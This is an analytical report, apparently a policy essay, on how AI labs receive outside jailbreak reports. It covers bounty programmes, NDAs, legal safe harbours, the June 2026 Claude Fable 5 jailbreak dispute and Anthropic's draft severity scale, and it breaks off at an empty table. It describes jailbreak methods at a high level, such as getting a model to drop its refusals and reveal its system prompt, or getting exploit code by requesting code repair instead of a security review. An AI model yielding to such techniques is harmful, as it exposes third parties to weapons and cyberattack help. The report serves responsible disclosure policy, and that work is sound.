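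The largest rewards are in OpenAI's security bounty, which the company enlarged in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, an exceptional critical finding can now earn a base payment of up to $100,000, and bonuses can raise the total to $172,000. The article describes a bounty for software vulnerabilities and does not mention jailbreaks. In July 2024, OpenAI's rules on Bugcrowd put the content of prompts and answers strictly out of scope unless there was also a "directly verifiable security impact". OpenAI has probably kept that exclusion, since nothing in the November changes suggests otherwise.

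In its 2024 rules, OpenAI told people to report model safety problems on a separate form instead of through the bounty. Four months later, it referred David Kuszmar to Bugcrowd, where, under those rules, he would have been redirected to that form.

### Google's case against jailbreak bounties

Google is the only one of these companies to have explained at any length why it does not pay for jailbreaks. Two of its reasons, already mentioned, are that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that it may be impossible to prevent them all. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a post about the first year of Google's rewards for generative-AI bugs, adds a third, which is that Google rewards the first person to report a bug and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same.

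The point about duplicates is the most practical of the three. Two people may submit prompts that share no wording but rely on the same trick, and a company that pays the first must decide whether the second has found anything new. Anthropic faces this problem whenever it judges whether a jailbreak is "novel". OpenAI largely avoided it in its GPT-5.5 campaign by setting one fixed challenge and promising the full reward to whoever met it first. Google's difficulty is real, but both competitors have run bounties despite it.

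The point about a user's own session is weak for weapons jailbreaks because their potential victims are outside the session. Google also concedes in the same post that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects".

Google also says that reports can be hard to reproduce. Its staff may try a reported prompt, fail to get the bad answer, and be unable to tell whether the report is mistaken or the answer appears about once in a hundred attempts. They would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing such a rare answer even once. This is a serious obstacle for reports of a single odd answer, but it matters much less for a universal jailbreak, which a handful of attempts should usually confirm.

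These reasons for Google not to pay for jailbreaks are much weaker reasons not to have an inbox for them. A company can accept a report without paying for it, deciding who reported it first or claiming that it can fix every other jailbreak. Google seemed to want to learn more, since it planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks and ways to classify them.

Google offers in-product feedback rather than an inbox. In October 2025 it moved its AI rewards into a dedicated programme, but jailbreaks were still out of scope, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported. Google still asked people to keep reporting jailbreaks through its in-product feedback tools, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that this feedback captures details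 such as the user's context and the model version, which safety teams need to diagnose the model's behaviour.

This argument is good but limited. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms don't collect this kind of detail. A button inside the product can record it automatically, even if the reporter doesn't know which version they were using.

Google's feedback options each cover one answer at a time, whereas a universal jailbreak is a method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", or report a legal issue and explain why the content is unlawful in their country. Neither option has a place to describe the technique, so a user also can't give its success rate or mention that it works on other companies' models. Google does not acknowledge a thumbs-down, and it warns on the legal form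 that submitting it does not guarantee action.

A Google reviewer who saw the conversation behind a flagged answer might work out the method from the prompt. But the reviewer would first have to pick that report out from all the other feedback, most of which is presumably about more ordinary problems. Someone who believes they have found a way to get weapons guidance from a major product has no way to mark their report as urgent.

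### SpaceXAI, Meta and Microsoft

SpaceXAI states in its bounty rules, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, that "model issues are out of scope for this program". xAI directs jailbreak reports to its AI safety team at safety@x.ai, in the file on its website that tells security researchers where to report problems. In principle, this is a better route for an outsider than Google's feedback buttons or OpenAI's private bounty, because anyone can use it to report any kind of harm and an email has room for a full account of the method.

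In June 2026, xAI's *Trust & Safety* page included the sentence "We take every report seriously." Eight months earlier, Barton-Cooper had sent a chemical-weapons report to safety@x.ai and received only an automated response.

Meta's bug bounty accepts reports about its language models if they demonstrate what Meta calls "integral privacy or security issues", such as a way to extract training data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave count Meta among the companies that explicitly exclude jailbreaks, but the clause on language models excludes them only indirectly. It describes the flaws Meta wants reported, and a prompt that produces weapons guidance without exposing anyone's data does not fit that description. Meta asks people to send feedback outside the bounty's scope through other channels.

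Microsoft took a similar approach in its December 2024 AI bounty terms, which may have changed since. It listed attacks that "generate content that is shown only to the attacker" among the issues that typically earn no reward. This describes nearly every jailbreak, because the attacker is the person who wants the answer.

Google, Meta and Microsoft thus have similar rules on which AI flaws they pay for. They will pay if a flaw exposes data or harms another user, but generally not if it helps the attacker do harm elsewhere.

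### The channels side by side

| Where a jailbreak report goes | Harms in scope | Who may submit | Payment | Promised reply time | Terms checked as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: biology bounty on HackerOne | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Up to $35,000 per novel jailbreak | None found | 2 June 2026 |
| Anthropic: public form | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Anyone | None mentioned | None found | 2 June 2026 |
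| Anthropic: usersafety@anthropic.com | Any jailbreak or model safety concern | Anyone | None mentioned | Acknowledgement in three business days, possibly for security flaws only | 27 July 2026 |
| Anthropic: modelbugbounty@anthropic.com | Any jailbreak or model safety concern | Anyone | None mentioned | Acknowledgement in three business days, possibly for security flaws only | 7 May 2026 |
| Anthropic: cyber programme on HackerOne | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA | None | None found | 3 August 2026 |
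| OpenAI: Bio Bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000; less for partial success | None found | 29 October 2026 |
| OpenAI: Safety Bug Bounty | Agent hijacking and other abuse; jailbreaks excluded, with rare exceptions | Researchers who apply | Rewards for in-scope flaws | None found | 25 March 2026 |
| OpenAI: security bounty | Software vulnerabilities; jailbreaks probably excluded | Security researchers | Up to $172,000 | None found | Payments November 2026; exclusion July 2024 |
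| Google: in-product feedback | Any unsafe or unlawful answer | Any user | None | None; no acknowledgement of a thumbs-down | August 2026 |
| SpaceXAI: safety@x.ai | Any model safety issue | Anyone | None mentioned | None found | August 2026 |
| Meta: bug bounty | Privacy and security flaws in language models | Security researchers | Rewards for in-scope flaws | None found | April 2026 |
| Microsoft: AI bounty | Flaws that affect someone besides the attacker | Security researchers | Typically nothing for a jailbreak | None found | December 2024 |

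Amazon and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not in the table, but they may still have reporting channels.

### Reporting one CBRN jailbreak to four labs

Suppose a chemist finds a prompt that gets detailed answers about chemical and biological weapons from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. She isn't in a bounty programme and doesn't know anyone at the companies.

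Anthropic and SpaceXAI are the easiest for a researcher to reach. She can send Anthropic the biological part through the public form and the whole finding by email, and she can send SpaceXAI the same email. In both cases she can explain the method, give success rates and propose a publication date. Neither company has given a firm date by which it will assess her report.

At Google, someone who finds a universal jailbreak can only flag individual answers. If the prompt produces thirty harmful answers, they can give each one a thumbs-down, but nothing connects the thirty flags to the same prompt. They could submit the jailbreak to Google's bug bounty in the hope that somebody there will pass it on, but that would go against the published rules.

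OpenAI's Bio Bounty pays well, but she may not be able to use it. She has to apply and wait to hear whether OpenAI will admit her. If it does, she signs an NDA and has to show that her prompt defeats OpenAI's biology challenge. The programme doesn't cover the chemical half of her finding. If OpenAI turns her down, she can argue for an exception under the Safety Bug Bounty or look for the model-safety form OpenAI mentioned in 2024.

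The two bounties could bring her as much as $85,000 if both companies admit her and her jailbreak earns the top reward at each. Because both require an NDA, it would be safer for the public if she reported through the open channels first and applied for the bounties later. That could cost her money, since Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks and does not say in its published terms whether one already sent through its public form still counts.

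She could also try to sell the jailbreak to 0DIN, a bounty programme outside the labs that pays for jailbreaks of several vendors' models. However, 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists a reward of $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's guardrails, at most a fiftieth of OpenAI's top reward. She would also have to trust another party with a weapons prompt, the concern that deterred Kuszmar from using Bugcrowd.

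None of the four labs offers to pass her report to the others. Anthropic asks anyone whose finding affects several AI services to "submit separate reports to each affected organization", so it clearly does not object to her telling its competitors.

Her position would be better if the same prompt had unlocked help with cyberattacks. She could then report it through Anthropic's open programme if it worked on Fable 5. She would have explicit permission to tell other vendors and an agreed way to publish. Anthropic could offer similar terms for CBRN jailbreaks, though it would probably need stricter limits on what a researcher could publish.

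### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has used a panel of outside experts to grade AI developers' safety practices since 2024, considered responsible disclosure and bug bounties in its Summer 2026 Safety Index. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for Risk Assessment, the category that covers both, while Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. They say a C+ means "uneven validity or elicitation" and "little external input".

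These grades are a poor guide to which company is easiest to report a jailbreak to. They cover all of risk assessment, so a company can make up for weak disclosure with good work elsewhere in the category. Google has the same grade as Anthropic, although Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports from outsiders through several channels and Google offers them only feedback buttons. SpaceXAI has the lowest grade of the five but publishes an address for jailbreak reports, which Google does not.

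## What may a researcher say afterwards, and are they legally protected?

A researcher who joins Anthropic's or OpenAI's biology bounty is allowed to attack the model but can say almost nothing about the results. Someone who emails a jailbreak to a lab without joining a programme has signed no NDA and is free to talk about it. However, she may have broken the lab's usage policy to find the jailbreak, and she can't be sure that a safe harbour written for security research protects her.

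### The confidentiality terms compared

On the help page for its biology bounty, Anthropic says participants may make public that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need permission to reveal anything else about it, including the test questions, how the classifiers work and the names of other participants. They also need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, "even resolved ones". Anthropic does not explain how it decides whether to consent, or how long that takes.

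Read literally, this ban could stop a participant from discussing a prompt she had seen on Reddit and reported, even though everyone else could still discuss it. One aim of the programme is to collect jailbreaks that are already circulating in public, yet Anthropic doesn't mention the usual NDA exception for public information. The help page is only a summary, so the agreement that participants sign may address this.

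Anthropic keeps much wider rights for itself. It may use, store, share or publish whatever a participant submits, indefinitely and without further obligation to her, so it could describe her jailbreak in a paper while she is still forbidden to mention it.

OpenAI placed "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under the NDA in its GPT-5.5 campaign of April 2026, and OpenAI (2025) had used the same wording for its GPT-5 bounty the previous August. An ongoing programme has since replaced these campaigns. OpenAI mentions only that participants will sign an NDA on the programme's page, so the scope may have changed. "Communications" is the broadest of the four terms and appears to cover the correspondence itself. If so, a participant could not reveal, for example, that OpenAI took three months to answer her or rejected her submission.

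Barton-Cooper and Gleave say Anthropic's cyber programme has no NDA and much looser terms, but these are harder to confirm. When Anthropic announced the programme, it invited submissions through HackerOne but did not set out these terms. They are plausible because they closely match what Anthropic already tells people who report software flaws.

If Anthropic copied those rules, they let it delay publication indefinitely. In its security policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it also tells them to disclose nothing until they have written notice from the company, and it sets no deadline for giving that notice.

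| | Anthropic biology bounty | OpenAI biology bounty | Anthropic cyber programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | Required | Required | None |
| What a participant may say freely | That the programme exists and that she takes part | Nothing listed | Her findings, once she has agreed the timing |
| Jailbreaks the lab has fixed | Only with express consent | No exception listed | Same as any other finding |
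| Telling another affected lab | No exception listed | No exception listed | Explicitly allowed |
| Telling a government | No exception listed | No exception listed | Not mentioned |
| When secrecy ends | No date | No date | On the agreed date |
| Source of the terms | Anthropic's help page, March 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 campaign page, April 2026 | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 |

### When the jailbreak also works on another lab's model

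Suppose a researcher joins Anthropic's biology bounty, submits a universal jailbreak and then finds that it works just as well on another lab's model. She wants to warn that lab.

Anthropic's terms may protect only what she learned through the programme, such as the test questions and the fact that Claude was vulnerable. She could then send the other lab her prompt and the answers from that lab's own model, without mentioning Claude. But Anthropic's ban covers "any jailbreaks", which may include the prompt itself, since she has already submitted it. The wording supports this broader reading, although the NDA's stated purpose of protecting the programme's confidentiality fits the narrower one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous, and a cautious lawyer would probably tell her to get consent.

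A researcher who asks Anthropic to let her tell other affected companies has a good argument. In its security policy, Anthropic asks researchers to tell every affected company and promises that it "will never attempt to restrict such disclosures". She can't rely on this promise alone, because the policy excludes red-teaming and model content, and a signed agreement would presumably outweigh a general statement on a website. But Anthropic would find it awkward to refuse her request.

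OpenAI's wording restricts her more, since it names both prompts and findings. If she joined both bounties, each lab would treat the same prompt as confidential. Submitting it to the second lab could breach her agreement with the first, even though both labs would want to know about it.

She could avoid some of this by warning the other lab before she signs anything, but it is unclear whether she could still answer any questions its engineers have later. It would be safer to ask, before she submits the jailbreak, for written permission to talk to other affected developers.

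She would have a similar problem with governments, because neither lab lists an exception for telling a regulator or a body such as the UK AI Security Institute. Some countries' whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking despite an NDA, but a developer whose model has a jailbreak has not necessarily broken any law. She has signed nothing under the cyber programme that would stop her from telling a government, although she might still have to wait for Anthropic to agree the timing.

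A researcher may say publicly that she takes part in Anthropic's bounty, but OpenAI does not list participation among the things a participant may disclose.

The warning might reach the other lab even if the participant says nothing. Anthropic has the right to share submissions, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the extent of this sharing made public. Until it is, a participant can't tell whether her silence leaves another company's users exposed.

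### Can a lab ban or sue the researcher?

Outside the bounties, the main legal difficulty is that testing a model's safeguards looks the same as misusing it. To check whether a model refuses weapons questions, a researcher has to send it prompts that the company's usage policy forbids. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these policies generally forbid prompts that elicit undesirable outputs, including some that are legal. Breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, and the company can then close the researcher's account or take legal action.

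A researcher is more likely to lose her account than to end up in court. Longpre and colleagues write that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They cite an article co-written by Reid Southen, who also co-wrote their paper. Their examples of lawsuits and legal threats come from research on social media and computer security, not generative AI. None of the jailbreak reporters described earlier mentions being sued, and AIM-Nelson complained that Anthropic had left the testing account open.

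Fear of these consequences may still affect what researchers do. Longpre and colleagues describe people who delay disclosure, share findings only with close contacts, or study milder problems than they otherwise would. This account draws on informal discussions with colleagues, which can't show how common such behavior is. A ban would particularly harm a researcher with a cross-model jailbreak, because she needs access to each model to check whether its developer has fixed it.

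Criminal law is another source of doubt. According to the security news outlet CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. The department defines this research as testing for, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability". It is unclear whether that includes getting a forbidden chemistry answer from a model the researcher is otherwise entitled to use. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets write that their company has urged the department to extend its protections to AI research, which suggests that they considered the existing policy insufficient. The policy also does not stop a company from suing.

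A lab can remove that last risk with a safe harbour. Anthropic promises in its security policy not to sue researchers, but the promise may not cover jailbreak testing because of the policy's exclusions. It makes the same promise in the rules of its security bounty, where jailbreaks are also out of scope. Under both documents, Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it does not promise to keep the researcher's account open.

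People in the biology bounty are better placed, because Anthropic explicitly authorises their red-teaming. They get this certainty only by signing the NDA.

### The 2024 safe harbour proposal and its uptake

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments to give independent researchers this kind of protection without requiring them to join a company's programme. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action over good-faith research that followed its vulnerability disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect safety researchers from account suspension.

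A company can't easily grant the second protection to everyone, because a malicious user could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts to authorise, or give researchers a transparent way to appeal a suspension. Prior authorisation would suit academics better than someone like Pliny the Liberator, who works under a pseudonym. Both could use an appeals process, but only after losing access.

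The legal protection in the proposal depends on what each company's disclosure policy covers. If the policy excludes jailbreaks, a researcher who tests for them can't follow it and so can't qualify for protection. Labs would therefore have to widen their policies as well as promise not to sue.

Almost a year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that still no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

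The clearest step since then is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) launched on 20 January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if third parties pursue them over authorised work. HackerOne's guidance specifically includes tests of "safety bypasses", which would cover jailbreaks. Anthropic decides for itself whether a researcher acted in good faith, but HackerOne says no company should decide this alone. If the two sides can't agree, HackerOne wants them to look to common standards.

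This would settle much of the legal uncertainty at any lab that adopted it. Whether it would protect researchers' accounts is less clear, because HackerOne does not specify what the limited exemptions include. Each programme can choose whether to adopt it, and doing so does not change what the programme accepts. A lab could therefore promise not to sue over a jailbreak and still decline to consider the report. The protection covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so someone who tests a prompt on five labs' models needs all five to adopt it.

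HackerOne has a commercial interest in persuading companies to use its framework, and it names Anthropic among its customers. Anthropic's HackerOne record from May 2026 does not show whether the company adopted the AI safe harbour for its security bounty, because that field is blank. The field for HackerOne's older safe harbour for software research is also blank, even though HackerOne turns that one on by default, so the blanks are probably weak evidence either way.

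### Permanent secrecy or a deadline?

There are good reasons to keep a CBRN jailbreak secret. It is dangerous for as long as it works, and the developer may not be able to stop it quickly. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks allows for some that exploit a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch. The scale also rates a technique as harder for attackers to discover if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

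Even a fixed jailbreak can be useful to an attacker. The developer may have blocked only one version of it, and someone may develop an old prompt into a better one, as the Ben-Gurion researchers did with the jailbreak from Reddit. Other labs' models may also still be vulnerable after one lab has fixed its own, which is as good a reason to tell those labs as it is to keep the prompt from the public. The current NDAs make it difficult to tell them.

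Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, objects to NDAs from the reporter's point of view. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote her asking why anyone would accept such terms just to point out an organisation's faults, perhaps without being paid. Her objection applies well to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 campaign, which required secrecy from everyone who joined but promised the full reward only to the first person who succeeded. It is weaker as an argument about public safety, because a weapons prompt is just as dangerous whether or not its finder was paid.

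Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue on public-safety grounds that the NDAs go beyond what safety requires and protect the labs' reputations more than they protect the public. They also warn that researchers who dislike the official terms may publish on social media instead, before any lab can respond. Anthropic has also warned that people without a legitimate, well-paid channel may sell jailbreaks on a black market. A bounty can reduce that danger even if it comes with an NDA, so the danger is a stronger reason to pay researchers than to let them publish.

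Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a fairly modest replacement. Researchers would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but could describe their work at a high level once the lab had fixed the problem or a reasonable period had passed. They could also notify governments and other affected labs. Both sides would therefore keep the prompt from the public, and they disagree mainly about disclosing facts such as which lab received a report, when, and what it did next.

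The case for secrecy is much weaker for these facts. An attacker gains very little from learning that a lab received a biology jailbreak in March and blocked it in June. Learning that a model has an unfixed jailbreak is more useful, because it suggests the model is worth attacking. But FAR.AI already publishes such information about named models.

A deadline would also have to work differently than it does for software. When a vendor ignores a software flaw, the finder can threaten to publish the details, which would at least let customers stop using the product. Publishing a jailbreak wouldn't let the potential victims of a chemical weapon protect themselves in this way. No responsible researcher would publish a working weapons prompt just because a deadline had passed, and the lab knows that. But a researcher could credibly threaten to announce that the lab had left a serious jailbreak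 open for six months, and the lab might well act to avoid that.

When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to publish details after 30 days for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for the rest, unless it has a compelling security reason to do otherwise. It could use the same structure in its biology bounty, with a default date for a high-level disclosure and an exception for cases that are too dangerous to disclose. The periods may need to be longer, because jailbreaks can be harder to fix.

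### Publishing without the prompt

Barton-Cooper's redacted account of his own jailbreak is an example of what a high-level disclosure might contain. He gave the success rate for each model, named the general kinds of technique he had used, and cited earlier published work on them.

He had removed parts of the prompt one at a time and tested the result on several models to find out which parts mattered. He published the results with a number in place of each part's name, so readers can see that removing one part weakened the attack on nearly every model, but not what that part was. A lab with the full version could use the same results to decide what to block.

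He was less restrictive with the models' harmful answers. He printed the opening lines and section headings of several, but removed quantities and procedures that someone could act on. This gives readers some idea of how specific the answers were, which they couldn't get from a success rate alone. A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed some of the biology answers and found that the instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong, but that the models had given extensive, actionable detail on especially dangerous topics. A researcher can use an assessment like this to show that the answers were serious without printing much of them.

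Barton-Cooper marked where he had cut something, so readers know what kind of information is missing. Applicants for the full version have to give a name, an organisation and an intended use.

Someone who had submitted the same jailbreak through either biology bounty would have needed the lab's permission to publish this account. The terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would probably allow most of it, even though some labs had not fixed the problem, because he had begun notifying them the previous September. The excerpts from the harmful answers might not be allowed, because the proposed NDAs would still cover "harmful model outputs", and Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say whether a redacted output counts as one.

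## Who decides how serious a reported jailbreak is?

When an outsider reports a jailbreak, the lab that built the model usually decides how serious it is. That rating affects how quickly the lab works on a fix, how much it pays under any bounty and whether it warns anyone else. Labs dispute severity even with FAR.AI, which tests models for them, and until mid-2026 the two sides had no common scale for rating it. In June 2026, a disagreement over one jailbreak took Anthropic's newest public model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic published a draft scale soon afterwards.

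### Grading behind closed doors

Anthropic and OpenAI can both vary their biology rewards with how well a jailbreak works, but neither publishes how it grades answers. A participant who gets a low award can't easily find out whether the lab treated her like everyone else, because the NDAs stop participants from comparing results. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI similarly complains that labs have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with the previous one.

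A lab has several reasons to give a reported jailbreak a low severity grade. A high grade commits its engineers to urgent work, and the quickest remedy is often a stricter classifier, which blocks more legitimate customers. A high grade may also mean a larger bounty payment and awkward questions from governments. These incentives can matter even when everyone acts in good faith, because many harmful answers are partly useful and partly wrong, and an employee who could reasonably grade one either way knows that a low grade causes less trouble.

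A lab also has a reason not to grade a finding too low, because it will look far worse if it dismisses a dangerous one that someone later uses to cause harm. Finders have a reason to grade high, since their pay and reputation may depend on the grade, so a lab can't simply accept their estimates.

Labs have good reasons to keep their test questions and answer keys secret. A grader marking an answer about a biological weapon needs a list of what a correct answer contains, and publishing that list would reveal part of the answer. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test, because a developer could train its classifier to block those exact questions and appear safer than it was. But a lab can explain what separates a low grade from a high one without publishing the questions, as Anthropic did for cyber jailbreaks in July 2026.

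### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

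Pliny the Liberator claimed a jailbreak almost immediately. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said was the model's system prompt. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. In its view, Pliny had persuaded the model to drop its conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

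Anthropic may well have been right about the danger, but it was using a narrow definition of a jailbreak. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Three weeks later, in its redeployment post, it defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, counted refusal training among those safeguards, and included a category for "minor" jailbreaks that do little harm. Pliny's result might have qualified as minor under the later definition. A company that can choose between the two definitions can dismiss a report without rating its severity.

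Amazon's researchers found a different method, which got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on both models on Friday 12 June. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, was running a script that polled Fable 5 that evening, and the script lost access less than five hours after the directive arrived.

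Every public description of Amazon's jailbreak suggests it was narrow rather than universal, because it opened up one kind of task. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison that the government's letter had not detailed its concern and that the evidence so far was verbal.

Katie Moussouris, whose criticism of NDAs is described above, gave an outside assessment of the jailbreak after Anthropic showed her the White House's report on it. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her. By her account, the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws planted in it. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied with an ordinary request to repair it. People then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris called this "the model working as intended" and argued that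 Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by running weaker models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

These are Anthropic's own tests, and it did not describe how it prompted the weaker models. A model pointed to the right passage of code has an easier job than one that has to search for a flaw. A cautious official could also reply that Amazon's demonstration used easy flaws, and that the same method on harder code might have drawn on abilities that only Fable 5 had. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Moussouris's account supports that for the examples in the report, but outsiders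 can't check what else the technique might have produced.

The government's reasoning is harder to assess. Willison cites an Axios article, based largely on unnamed sources, that attributed the dispute partly to personality clashes. One source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude at Anthropic might be enough to end the dispute. If that is accurate, the two sides were negotiating over more than the severity of the jailbreak.

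Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, claims that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not say that. The figure is Anthropic's own and applies only to this technique.

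The fix probably did little to hinder attackers, because when the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had just found could do the same work. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is close to the drawback Moussouris had predicted.

Anthropic and the government had rated the severity of the same finding at opposite ends of the range, and neither had a published standard to cite. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

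### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July and said it was working on the scale with its Glasswing partners. These partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so the company that reported the Fable 5 jailbreak was helping to write the rules for grading future jailbreaks.

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points to find its level.

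| Axis | What the grader asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
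| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization both involve expertise, but of different kinds. The capability gain score falls if the attacker still needs hacking expertise, for example to pick out the two real vulnerabilities among twenty that a jailbreak produces. Ease of weaponization concerns the skill with language models needed to run the jailbreak, assuming the attacker already has the instructions. A jailbreak could therefore help a professional hacker a great deal and still score low on ease of weaponization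 because it takes a gifted prompter to run it.

If capability gain is zero, the grader stops there and records CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is. Anthropic's test results would put Amazon's finding at this level, provided Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was fair. The rule would then settle the June dispute in Anthropic's favour, which is a reason to examine it carefully. It is still a sensible rule, because a jailbreak that gives attackers only what they already have does little extra harm.

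Anthropic may raise the computed level if the points seem to understate the real risk, but may not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output dangerous enough to need a response on its own, a weakness that will take a long time to patch, and a jailbreak that becomes materially worse when combined with another open finding.

This rule makes it harder to grade a jailbreak too low, but only after someone has scored the axes. A lab that wants a mild result can score capability gain at zero, which sets the floor at CJS-0. The most important decision is therefore whether existing tools could do what the jailbroken model does, and the lab makes it using tests that only its own staff may have seen.

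Anthropic plans to use the grade to decide how to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, it says it will begin preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity", and it is setting up a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock. Since Anthropic confirms the severity, a reporter who disagrees with the grade can't trigger these mitigations. Its example of the top class is also an extreme one, a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems.

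### Scoring the same discovery at two dates

The Log4Shell example in Anthropic's appendix also involves the rules on breadth and discretion. In this hypothetical, a jailbroken model finds this one flaw, first in December 2021 and then today.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell in December 2021, so capability gain is above zero and the grader goes on to the other axes. If the technique finds only this flaw, it scores zero for breadth, which lowers the total. But Log4Shell was a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, and Anthropic gives almost exactly this case as a reason to raise the final level. A grader who relied only on the total could badly understate the danger, so someone has to use the discretion to raise the level.

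Today, capability gain is zero even though the model has done the same thing, so the result is CJS-0 and the grader doesn't need to score the other three axes.

Because the baseline moves, weak safeguards at one company could lower the severity grades given to jailbreaks of another company's models. FAR.AI's toolkit, for example, cheaply jailbroke Grok 4.5 but found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. If a jailbroken Grok 4.5 can do a task, a grader might decide that a new jailbreak of Fable 5 for that task adds nothing.

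This is partly fair, since an attacker would presumably choose the weaker model. FAR.AI itself argues that the ecosystem's security depends on the weakest frontier models available. But the reasoning could become circular when a jailbreak works across models. If one prompt works on five labs' models, each lab could say that the other four already provide the capability, and all five could record CJS-0.

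In its June statement, Anthropic stressed that other models had found Amazon's vulnerabilities without any bypass. If graders always compared a jailbreak with what other models do without being jailbroken, the grading would no longer be circular. Anthropic mentions "other, weaker AI models" in its criteria but does not say whether a jailbroken one counts. It should settle this before other companies copy the scale.

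### When keeping quiet lowers the score

Suppose a researcher spends an afternoon finding a prompt that gets expert-level help with many kinds of cyberattack and works on the first try. Here is how a grader would score the prompt if she tells only the lab, and if she posts it online.

| | She tells only the lab | She posts it publicly |
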